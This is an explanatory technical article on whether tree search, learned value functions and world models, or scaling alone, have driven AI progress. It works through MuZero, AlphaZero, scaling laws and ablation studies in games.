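# Search, Learned Values and World Models Compared with Scaling Alone as Sources of AI Progress

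## The three components, scaling, and the question between them

Researchers often contrast two routes by which artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced. The first combines separate mechanisms: a search that looks ahead through possible actions, a learned estimate of how good a situation is, and a learned predictor of an action's effects. The standard examples are AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from the London laboratory DeepMind, and the programs DeepMind developed from it. On the second route, developers keep the method largely the same and enlarge the neural network, its training data and the computation used to train it. The usual example is OpenAI's GPT series, networks that learn by predicting the next piece of text.

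Whether scaling or the combination of search, learned values and world models has contributed more to AI progress is partly a historical question and partly a forecasting one. If growth in size explains most past progress, progress on harder tasks should follow the supply of chips, data and money. If combining components explains much of it, progress also depends on finding components that suit a new task and on the engineering to make them work together. The dispute is harder to follow because "scaling" has several meanings, and because the best-known text in favour of scaling recommends search.

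### One position on a board

In a chess position with about thirty legal moves, a *policy* is a rule or network that assigns a probability to each move, perhaps 0.5 to castling, 0.2 to a knight move, and small shares to the rest. A *value function* returns one number for the position, the total reward the player can expect from there on. In chess the only reward comes at the end, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so the value is an expected result. Google DeepMind (2020), introducing its program MuZero, described the value as how good the position is and the policy as which action is best.

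The value of a position depends on who is playing it. The explanatory essay *EfficientZero: How It Works* (2021) gives the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen starting a game against an ordinary player with eight points' worth of pieces fewer. The correct value for Carlsen is still high because of how well he will play from there. So whenever a policy improves, the old value function is out of date, and a learning system has to keep revising both.

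To choose a move, White has to predict where each move leads and compare the values of the resulting positions, because the value of the present position alone is not enough. A *world model* is a learned predictor of what follows an action. It is hardly needed in chess, since a programmer can write down the rules and get perfect predictions from them. A warehouse robot has to learn the predictor from experience because it has no such set of rules.

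*Tree search* uses these pieces to look ahead through branching sequences of actions before choosing one. With thirty moves at every turn, four turns make 810,000 sequences, so a useful search must be selective. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), the main kind in these systems, grows its tree one position at a time. Each pass, or *simulation*, starts at the current position and chooses moves with a formula that balances the probability the policy gives a move against how good the move has looked so far. When the pass reaches a position outside the tree, the network estimates that position's policy and value, and the search uses the value to update the average for each move on the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the program picks a move according to how often the search visited it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning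 with a Learned Model*, used 800 simulations per search when MuZero played board games and 50 when it played Atari video games. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from early versions, which judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. MuZero uses the network's estimate instead.

The same search also produces the network's training targets. The visit counts form a policy that is usually better than the network's initial policy, because they reflect positions several moves ahead. Training therefore moves the network's policy towards the visit counts and its value estimate towards the result of the game. The next search starts from better estimates and returns better moves, which become the next targets. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College summarise AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, as this loop. It is a form of *distillation*, which means training a network to reproduce the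 outputs of a slower or stronger system.

*EfficientZero* describes search as fundamentally a way to make the network's estimates agree with one another. For example, if the policy gives left and right equal probability but the predicted rewards are +1,000 for left and −1,000 for right, search shifts the policy toward left. Search adds no facts about the world by itself, so with bad training data the estimates would become consistent but stay wrong. Real outcomes are needed to correct them.

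In MuZero, the parts have become interdependent. One function turns the observations so far into an internal state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). A second takes a state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next state, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). A third predicts a policy and a value from any state, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). Schrittwieser and colleagues trained all three jointly, over five predicted steps at a time, to minimise the sum of the errors in reward, value and policy. The internal state need only contain the information that planning uses, so it need not represent the board. An engineer therefore cannot remove the world model and leave the rest of the system unchanged, because the value function takes the world model's states as input.

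### Scaling and scaling laws

*Scaling* means increasing network size, data or training compute while the method stays the same, and a *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates performance to one of those quantities. The independent writer Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, works through an example from OpenAI's language models:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day) and L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times the compute would reduce it to about 1.24. The exponent is small, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by only about a tenth.

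A curve of this kind predicts loss but not abilities, so it isn't enough to credit scale with a particular ability. Gwern asks what a network with that lower loss would be able to do, and answers "I don't know." Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) also distinguish the two in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They argue that evidence could refute the claim that error falls as a power of compute, but not the claim that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge along the way, because the second claim doesn't specify which abilities or when.

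The formula also includes only training compute. A program that searches uses *inference compute* as well, the computation a trained system performs when it answers or acts, and it needs more of it for every move. A comparison that counts only one kind of compute will favour whichever system uses more of the other.

Systems with search also grew large. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, is a famous case for combining components, and OpenAI's estimates, which Gwern reproduces, put its training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half of GPT-3's.

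### Three meanings of "scaling alone"

People who say that scaling alone explains progress may mean one of three things. The first is that the same method keeps improving as it gets larger. GPT-3 is the clearest example, with 117 times as many parameters (adjustable weights) as GPT-2 and an architecture that dated from early 2018. The second, broader meaning is that any general method able to use more computation beats methods built on human knowledge of the task. Under this meaning, a bigger search and a switch from one general method to another both count as scaling. The third is that the field needs only larger budgets, not new ideas. AlphaZero fits the second meaning well but the third poorly, because somebody had to devise the loop between search and network before anyone could enlarge it.

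Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward), defends the broad claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the text that advocates of scale cite most. He finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the task into their programs, which helped for a while and then stalled, and a more general method using far more computation overtook them. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, with little learning. For Go, twenty years later, Sutton credits search together with a value function that the program learned by playing itself. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily.

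Sutton objects to hand-built knowledge, and a program like AlphaZero illustrates his lesson. He advises against building in ideas about space, objects or other agents, and wants researchers to build in only the methods that can discover such things. A world model therefore fits his advice if the system learns it for itself, but the chess rules built into AlphaZero are a concession.

Gwern goes further. His "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The argument runs through text prediction. A network first lowers its error by learning letter frequencies and spelling. After that it can improve only by handling grammar, then by keeping track of which characters in a story are alive, then by knowing that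 ice cream in a freezer will not melt. Gwern puts human error at about 0.7 bits per character, and thinks that the last few tenths of a bit above that level demand most of what people call intelligence. He grants that it might have failed in practice, since the text required might not exist or the network might have had to be impossibly large. GPT-3 persuaded him that the doubters were wrong. He contrasts this view with a "weak" hypothesis that he attributes to DeepMind, on which researchers must invent many large modules one by one. (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the same two adjectives differently, for falling error and for emerging abilities.)

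Even Gwern expected future AI to involve planning. In 2020 he imagined a huge network, pretrained on text, video and other data, as the backbone of a "MuZero-like" agent working on thousands of tasks. An editor's note on that passage from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." Elsewhere he overstates his case by writing that MuZero learned tree search implicitly, just by training to predict reward. The published system ran an explicit tree search in both training and play.

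Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates two readings of Sutton. On the "soft" reading, approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. On the "hard" reading, scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language processing researchers hold the hard version, and asks whether large language models (LLMs) fit even the soft one. A Go program can use computation to generate its own games and choose where to learn, but a language model needs text from people, and the quality of that text depends on what they had reason to write. A larger language model therefore takes in more human knowledge along with more computation. Sutton raised the same doubt in a September 2025 podcast interview, which Rogers quotes, describing language models as a use of massive computation and also as "a way of putting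 in lots of human knowledge".

The objection is weaker in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a *verifier*, a program or network that judges whether an answer or a step is correct, can do part of the human author's work. A language model can produce many attempts and learn from those that pass, much as a Go program learns from the games it wins. Rogers's post allows for this, since it links the dependence on people to subjects where much of what the network has to capture is human knowledge, not only physics or abstract logic.

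### From AlphaGo to reasoning models

AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating the games of human experts, and its search used the rules of Go, which were programmed in. AlphaZero dropped the human games and learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing itself, though its programmers still supplied the rules. Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* presents MuZero's learned world model as the step beyond AlphaZero. With that model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three games and also played 57 Atari games. It still received some information about the rules, as the slides from Harvey Mudd College note: the legal moves in the current position, and a signal when the game had ended and who had won. EfficientZero (2021) made three main changes to MuZero to improve *sample efficiency*, meaning how little experience a system needs to reach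 a given performance, and passed the human median on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. Reasoning language models, which reached the public with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are more loosely related to these systems. Reinforcement learning trains them to write out long working before they answer, so they too use inference compute on a problem. But a written chain of steps, even one that revises earlier steps, is not a tree search in the sense above, and these models resemble AlphaGo more than AlphaZero because they start from human text.

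### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence for a component comes from an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and measures how much performance drops. If a program does far worse without search while the network, data and total computation stay equal, search contributed substantially to its performance. The case is stronger if a larger network cannot make up the difference with a similar amount of computation. Evidence for scale would be performance that continues to follow its scaling curve while the method stays fixed, or a large network without search that matches a smaller one with search, using the same total computation for training and inference. Distillation complicates the second test. If the large network learned from moves chosen by search, its success shows that search can be dropped during play, but leaves open whether it could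 have been dropped in training.

Published scores rarely isolate the contribution of one component. Schrittwieser and colleagues report a median of 2,041 percent of human performance for MuZero across the 57 Atari games, against 1,921 percent for R2D2, the best earlier system, which learned without a world model. MuZero also used fewer frames of play, 20 billion to R2D2's 37.5 billion. Both comparisons favor MuZero, which plans, but the two systems also differed in their networks and training, so the gap in scores does not measure what search contributed.

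More surprisingly, MuZero finished slightly above AlphaZero in Go by Elo, a rating in which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91 percent. It did so without the rules AlphaZero was given and with a smaller network at each position in the tree, 16 layers of the main building block instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues conjecture that the program may be storing computation in the tree and building on it at each further step. The essay *EfficientZero* calls the result "still kinda confusing".

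With language models, the training data may also explain progress. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes rising benchmark scores to the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts for questions and worked answers that target the abilities being tested. A higher score might then reflect a larger network, a better method or better-targeted examples. It might also reflect a better *harness*, the software around a language model that manages its tools, memory and repeated attempts.

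Even a full record of size, data and method might not settle how much each contributed to progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements to language model training algorithms reduce loss more at large amounts of compute than at small ones. If a new method does almost nothing for a small training run but helps a large one a great deal, ablations on the two runs will give very different estimates of its value, and both will be correct.

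## What theory says about combining search, values and models

Ablation results are easier to interpret with a theory of what each part does and when it should fail. The theory of tree search explains why a policy, a value function and a world model can achieve more together than apart. It also shows that extra search can make a program's choices worse when the value estimates are wrong.

### One simulation, step by step

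In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, divides the simulation described above into four stages. *Selection* chooses a path through the tree, *expansion* adds a new position to the tree, *evaluation* uses the network to estimate that position's value, and *backup* passes the value back along the path. Backup switches the value to the other player's perspective at each level, because a position worth 0.7 to White is worth 0.3 to Black. The first AlphaGo also used its policy to play both sides from the new position to the end of the game and mixed the result with the network's value, but later versions dropped these playouts.

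The score used in selection comes from a rule called PUCT:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here P(a) is the *prior*, the probability that the policy gives to move a. n(a) is the number of simulations that have already tried the move, N is the total for all moves from that position, and Q(a) is the average value those simulations returned. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is larger for moves with a higher prior or fewer visits so far.

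For example, a position might have two moves, A and B, to which the policy gives priors of 0.8 and 0.2. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.4 and every simulation through B returns 0.6, on a scale from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. With c = 1 and Q = 0 for an untried move, both scores are 0 before the first simulation, and the search picks A because its prior is higher. A then scores 0.4 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.8 against 0.2 for B, so the search stays with A. But B's score grows with √N while A's falls, and on the eleventh simulation B leads for the first time, by 0.632 to 0.630. B's score then includes its value of 0.6, and the next seven simulations also go to B.

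| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Expected result if the value estimates are right | Expected result if they are the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (policy alone) | – | – | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 22 | 28 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The expected results assume that the program picks each move in proportion to its visits. After ten simulations, the program does slightly worse than the policy alone because it has not yet tried B, even though every value estimate is correct. After 50 simulations, the search has reversed the policy's preference, and the program does better than the policy alone.

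The last column uses the same estimates, but now A is really worth 0.6 and B 0.4. The search produces the same visits as before, so 50 simulations turn a correct preference for A into a mistaken preference for B. More simulations make this worse. At 800, about 86 percent of the visits go to B, and the expected result drops to roughly 0.43.

Unlike the example, a real search is partly protected from such an error because it keeps reaching new positions, whose values may correct it, and reaches actual results near the end of a game. Jang describes how that protection can fail in Go. If programs in training always resign lost games early, they stop producing finished boards, and the value network gets worse at evaluating late positions. The search then passes the bad values up the tree. He suggests playing about a tenth of the games to the end so that the training data still includes real outcomes.

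### How the parts depend on one another

A Go player can have up to 361 moves to choose from, and a game can last 300 moves, which gives about 361³⁰⁰ sequences, a number with 768 digits. Jang divides the problem into breadth and depth. The policy limits breadth by directing the search to a few plausible moves, and the value function limits depth by estimating the result without playing the game out. With five plausible moves at each turn and a value estimate after ten turns, fewer than ten million sequences remain, and PUCT visits only a small part of those. The world model, or a set of programmed rules, generates the future positions that the value function evaluates.

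A value function and a world model can replace the policy, since a program could evaluate all 361 successor positions and rank them. Jang thinks this would probably work, though it takes more computation per position. He sees a stronger reason to keep the policy during training, because it stores what the search has found.

A system without a world model can still learn the value of each action directly from experience. In *Q-learning*, it does this by adjusting its estimate for an action to match the reward it received plus its highest estimate for the actions available next. But it can only learn from situations it has been through, whereas search with a world model can evaluate actions that nobody has tried. A world model is therefore most useful where trying actions is slow, expensive or dangerous.

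### Search as policy improvement

A *policy improvement operator* is a procedure that takes a policy and returns one with at least as high an expected reward from every situation, and a higher one from at least one situation. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from *greedification*, shifting probability towards actions with higher estimated values. If the estimates are exact for the current policy, greedification guarantees improvement. If they are approximate, the new policy is only sure to be better by the system's own estimates, which can be a poor guide to actual reward, as the last column of the table shows.

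PUCT began as a hand-made formula, and its connection to policy improvement became clear later. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the visit counts approximate the policy y that maximises

Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), where λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

The sum is the expected value of y according to the search. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y is from the prior P, and |A| is the number of available actions. The search therefore favors high value, with a penalty for moving away from P that shrinks as simulations accumulate. In the two-move example, λ is about 0.14 after 50 simulations, and the exact solution gives A 44 percent and B 56 percent, the same shares as 22 and 28 visits.

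Visit shares approximate the exact solution poorly when there are few simulations per action. Grill and colleagues show that the gap is at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), where |A| is the number of actions and N the number of simulations, if the exact solution stays constant during the search. With two moves and 50 simulations, the gap is at most 2 percentage points. With Go's 362 options (361 points and a pass), the bound rises to 88 percentage points, so it rules out little. To avoid this error, they used the exact solution in place of the visit counts. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, this helped a great deal at five simulations per move but made little difference from about 24 upwards.

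Their result also makes search look more like ordinary reinforcement learning. Several algorithms without search solve nearly the same optimisation problem, but estimate action values from experience instead of from a tree. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) combined a policy update that penalises large changes with an auxiliary objective of learning a world model. It matched MuZero on Atari without deep search, which suggests that a deep tree may add little where good action values are available without one.

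Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, studied how to guarantee that a small search improves a policy. They first show that trying only the most probable actions can make the results worse. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy's expected value is 0.2. A program that uses two simulations to try the two most probable actions, then plays the better one, gets 0 because it never tries the third.

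Their alternative adds an independent random number g(a), drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each action's probability. Choosing the action with the highest total is equivalent to drawing an action from the policy. The program searches the few actions with the highest totals, adds to each total a term that rises with the value the search found, and plays the action with the highest new sum. The search always includes the action the policy would have drawn, and the added term can replace it only with an action of equal or higher value, so the result is at least as good as a draw from the policy, whatever the random numbers are. In the three-action example, two simulations find the good action about 49 percent of the time, so with a strong enough value term the expected result rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

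The guarantee matters in training because a policy that learns from worse moves can stop improving. On a 9×9 Go board, Danihelka and colleagues found that MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while their version learned with two. The original search already worked well with large simulation budgets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a proof of improvement is unusual among variants of MCTS, which researchers often use as heuristics. Jang says the same of AlphaGo's search.

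The proof requires correct values for the actions searched. With a learned world model, the predicted rewards and states must be correct, as well as the value function. The proof also covers only the policy the search produces. The network then has to learn to imitate that policy, and an imperfect copy may lose some of the gain.

Search can also look further ahead than one move. Oren and colleagues study a system that can change its behaviour only in a limited set of situations. They prove that finding the best possible update amounts to solving a smaller decision problem within that set, using the existing policy's values for everything outside it. If those values are exact, the solution is at least as good as choosing the best single action and then returning to the old policy, which is an argument for deep search. But they also count repeated training on stored experience as a way to solve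 the smaller problem, because the stored transitions act as an implicit world model. Their theorem therefore supports planning in a broad sense, but does not show whether tree search is the best way to do it.

### Credit assignment

Search affects what a system can learn from a game as well as which move it plays. Jang imagines two equally strong Go players who play 100 games of 300 moves each, with one winning 51 and the other 49. He supposes that the winner made one better move, by chance, in a single game and otherwise played as usual. Only one of the roughly 30,000 moves is then informative, but a simple learning rule would reinforce every move in every won game. The score is also weak evidence, because between equal players luck alone typically shifts a player's win total by about five games in either direction. Distinguishing a true 51 percent player from an equal one with reasonable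 confidence would take around 10,000 games.

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions contributed to a result. A standard way to reduce noise in the training signal is to subtract a baseline from the result. The baseline is the result the player could expect from that position, so training reinforces only moves that did better than expected. This baseline is a value function, so learned values help even without search.

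Tree search provides a training target at every move, even in games the player lost, because its visit counts indicate which moves the policy should have preferred. Jang contrasts this with current reinforcement learning for language models, which generally treats an entire answer as one action and rewards it at the end. He says PUCT doesn't transfer easily to text because a language model rarely produces the same continuation twice, so few visits accumulate on any one continuation.

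The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of search. The value function still has to learn from the results of games, and each game supplies one win or loss, so part of the credit-assignment problem remains when training it. The problem is easier there, though, because almost anyone can judge a nearly finished Go board. Once a network has learned to do so, search can use its judgements of late positions to evaluate earlier ones.

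Better targets can also come from sources other than tree search. For the video game StarCraft, where a program cannot easily simulate the future, Jang describes a method that uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train several specialist policies, each to beat a fixed opponent. Another policy then learns from the specialists' moves. The Dwarkesh Podcast discussion treats this as a substitute for search, with the specialists providing the better label for each action.

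### Errors in the world model

A learned world model makes mistakes, unlike the programmed rules of Go or chess, and these mistakes compound because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If each step has a 5 percent chance of error, a ten-step prediction is entirely correct about 60 percent of the time, and a fifty-step prediction about 8 percent.

The effect of world-model errors on predicted reward can grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose the model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability at each step, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. After t steps the predicted distribution of states can be off by up to tε, and adding this up over H steps gives a possible error of ε · H(H + 1)/2 in the total reward. With ε at 1 percent, the error is at most 0.15 over five steps but 12.75 over fifty, which is 85 times larger for a horizon ten times longer.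 This is a worst case, and errors often cancel or turn out not to matter. But it explains why systems with learned world models tend to predict only a short way ahead and use a value function to estimate the reward beyond that. The best depth depends on whether the model or the value function is more accurate.

MuZero was trained to predict only five steps ahead, so any branch of its search that goes deeper relies on longer-range predictions than MuZero was trained to make.

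Searching over many options adds another kind of error. Suppose thirty chess moves are equally good, and the program's estimate of each is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The move with the highest estimate will then look about 0.2 better than it is, because picking the highest estimate tends to pick a move whose value was overestimated. MCTS reduces this error by averaging many values under each move. But averaging doesn't remove errors that run in the same direction across a whole family of positions, so the search will favour positions that the network consistently overvalues.

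Oren and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies each action's estimated advantage over the current policy by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the error in the estimate and τ² is the variance they expect in the true advantages. When the two variances are equal, the estimate is halved. This improved aggregate performance in several kinds of reinforcement learning, including a Gumbel version of AlphaZero on 9×9 Go and chess. The correction assumes that errors average out to zero, so it wouldn't fix a value network that is consistently wrong about a type of position.

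### What a world model can leave out

A world model doesn't have to predict everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a world model *value equivalent* to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same answer as the environment whenever the system computes

expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state

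for any policy and value function in the set. (γ is a discount for later rewards.) A delivery robot's world model can be value equivalent while ignoring the colour of the walls, since wall colour affects neither where the robot ends up nor what it earns. This saves capacity, and it makes the compounding of errors less serious, because mistakes about irrelevant details cost nothing.

MuZero is close to this idea in practice, since its internal state has "no explicit semantics" (Charles University, *NPFL139, Lecture 12*).

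A world model that leaves out details is useless for later tasks that depend on them. If the robot is later rewarded for finding the red wall, for example, its model can't help. Grimm and colleagues also prove that fewer world models qualify as the set of policies and value functions grows, and that only the real environment's dynamics qualify when the set includes all of them. A system that has to handle many tasks can therefore leave out much less than one built for a single game, which makes its world model harder to learn. Search adds a related risk because it may try sequences of actions unlike anything in the training data, where nothing ensures that the predicted values are right.

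### When extra training signals help

Many improvements to these systems train the network to predict something extra. EfficientZero, for instance, trains its world model to predict the internal state that the network will compute from the next real observation. Whether an extra prediction target is worth adding depends partly on the amount of data, as basic statistics shows.

The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose a system estimates a quantity from n direct observations, each with a variance of 1. The estimate has no bias, and its variance is 1/n. A second source of information has almost no variance but is off by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01. With 10 observations, the data alone have a squared error of 0.1, and the best weighted combination of the two sources reduces it by 91 percent. With 10,000 observations, the best combination reduces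 the squared error by 1 percent.

By the bias-variance argument, auxiliary signals should matter greatly for a program with two hours of play per game and far less for one with billions of frames. This gives some support to advocates of scaling, since enough data should make many clever additions redundant. But the argument applies only to parts that substitute for data. Search at decision time uses computation on the current position, and the argument doesn't imply that search must become less valuable as data grow. A signal that reveals something the direct observations never contain would also keep its value. And data may always be scarce for tasks where each attempt takes months or is very expensive.

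### World models inside general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent must have learned how its environment works, even if it is called "model-free" because it has no separate predictor. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions, and a route from every state to every other. The agent observes the state fully and acts deterministically. It receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one, or else reach this third state". For every goal with up to n stages, its probability of success is assumed to be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve.

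Under those assumptions, anyone who can query the agent's choices can estimate the probability p that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent bets. The agent might be asked to take an action 100 times in a certain state, and to bet with its first move on whether a particular outcome will occur at most k times or more than k times. A capable agent picks the likelier side. If the outcome's true probability is 0.3, the agent's choice switches when k is about 30, so the switching point shows the probability. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour alone.

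The bound tightens slowly as goals get longer. For p = 0.5 and an agent that achieves 90 percent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 stages and 0.07 for goals of 101. The estimates can miss rare events entirely, because even with 101 stages the possible error on an event with probability 0.01 is larger than 0.01. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful can be inferred about the probabilities from an agent that only optimises the immediate result of its next action, since its choices need not depend on them.

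*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For random agents, the estimates are less accurate and δ has to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that a narrower range of goals is enough, which brings the result a little closer to real systems.

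The theorem doesn't show that an agent needs a separate world model. Richens and colleagues prove their result for any sufficiently competent agent, whatever its architecture or training. If a single network reaches that competence without a predictor, the information is in its policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has many meanings, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Recovering the probabilities takes a long series of artificial goals, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent itself can plan with this information by running it forward to compare possible futures.

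The theorem also does not show which of the two routes is more efficient. A separate world model might reach the required accuracy with far less experience, or a large network might acquire the same knowledge as a by-product of training on many tasks. Richens and colleagues do rule out an agent becoming competent at long, varied goals without learning much about its environment. That fits the mathematics of value equivalence, in which a world model can ignore less of the environment as the range of tasks grows.

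## Experiments that remove one component at a time in games

If search, learned values and a world model depend on one another, as the theory suggests, removing one also makes the others less useful. An ablation therefore measures what a component adds when all the others are present, which can be very different from what it adds alone.

Suppose a program scores 25 points without either of two parts, 50 with either one and 100 with both. Removing either part from the full program lowers its score by 50 points. These losses sum to 100, but the two parts together added only 75, so the losses can't be each part's share of the gain. If two parts do the same job, removing either one doesn't lower the score, but removing both makes the program play badly. Testing every combination would distinguish these cases, but three parts require eight versions of the program and ten parts require 1,024, so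 researchers usually remove one part at a time.

The results also depend on when researchers remove a component. Switching search off in a finished program takes less compute than training a new one without it, but the network keeps everything it learned from search.

Chance differences between training runs can also hide a small effect. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero ten times with the same settings on each of five Atari games. The standard deviation of the final scores was 7 percent of their average on Ms. Pacman but 81 percent on Q*bert. A single Q*bert run with a component removed would therefore be weak evidence of that component's effect.

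### Go programs with search switched off

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament that included both the full AlphaGo Zero program and its bare network, which played the move its policy rated most probable. The full program, with five seconds to search at each move, reached 5,185 Elo, while the bare network reached 3,055. The gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

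Even without search, the network finished only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which searched using 176 graphics processors. Much of the network's strength came from search, because it had trained for 40 days, over 29 million games, to imitate the moves that search preferred. The 2,130 points therefore measure only what search adds during play and exclude what it contributed during training.

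In another experiment, Silver and colleagues changed the source of the training data by training a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, and at first it also played better, but within 24 hours of training the self-taught network was beating it. This suggests that moves chosen by search are better training targets than expert moves, although the self-taught network also learned from different positions and could keep generating new ones.

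Silver and colleagues also measured the effect of network design, using a better experiment than simply removing one component. AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated Lee Sedol, had separate networks for policy and value, built from ordinary convolutional layers (layers that scan the board for local patterns). AlphaGo Zero had one network for both, built from residual layers, which add their output to their input. The researchers trained all four combinations on the same fixed set of games and gave each the same search. Residual layers added over 600 Elo, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. They attribute the second gain partly to more efficient computation, but mainly to training one internal representation to serve both purposes. Together, the two changes added more than half as much Elo as search during play, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from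 different tournaments.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero networks with a fixed number of search simulations, then varied the number used during play, down to none. On Ms. Pacman, search beat the policy alone at every stage of training. In Go, the gain from longer searches was much larger and also lasted throughout training. The researchers suggest that planning matters most in games that demand precise calculation.

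### Search in training and search in play

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used search for some purposes and not others. Their eight tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a toy version of Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three tasks that involved controlling a simulated body (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid).

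MuZero uses search in three ways: to set the policy's training targets, to choose actions during training (which determines the situations the program encounters), and to choose actions after training. In the simplest version tested by Hamrick and colleagues, the program looked one step ahead to compute its targets and otherwise acted on its policy alone, without search. The other versions added deep search for these uses, one after another. The researchers scaled the scores so that an untrained policy scored 0 and the full MuZero scored 100.

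| Jobs done by deep search | Median score across tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Training targets | 68.5 |
| Actions during training | 66.7 |
| Training targets and actions during training | 90.3 |
| All three | 100 |

Better targets alone add 21.8 points and better actions alone add 20.0. Together they add 43.6, so their contributions are roughly additive in this case. Search after training adds only the last 9.7 points.

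Results varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. Cheetah, Sokoban and Go gained more from better targets, and the other five gained more from better actions during training. Performance on Hero and Minipacman was highest when search chose the actions but did not set the targets. Search after training was crucial in Acrobot and Go but added little elsewhere, so Go is a poor guide to how much search contributes in general. The Go result is consistent with the large gap in AlphaGo Zero's ratings.

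Hamrick and colleagues also limited how deep the search could go during training. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Ms. Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go but hurt in Minipacman. In another test, the program used the exploration formula only for its first move and then followed its policy for the rest of each simulation. This changed the results only in Go. The number of simulations had a strong effect in every task, and in many tasks too many simulations made the learned policy worse.

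One-step lookahead needs very little from a world model. Hamrick and colleagues note that an algorithm without a world model could do the same thing, so some of these tasks may not require one for a high final score. They also suggest that the tasks may demand less reasoning than researchers assumed. Their experiments gave each program plenty of training data, so they don't show how much planning helps when data are scarce.

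### When a better simulator does not help

An inaccurate world model might explain the small gain from search after training. To check, Hamrick and colleagues had trained programs search with the real game simulator instead of the learned model. The median gain across tasks was only about 2 points. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations, though the simulator also included information that players cannot see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

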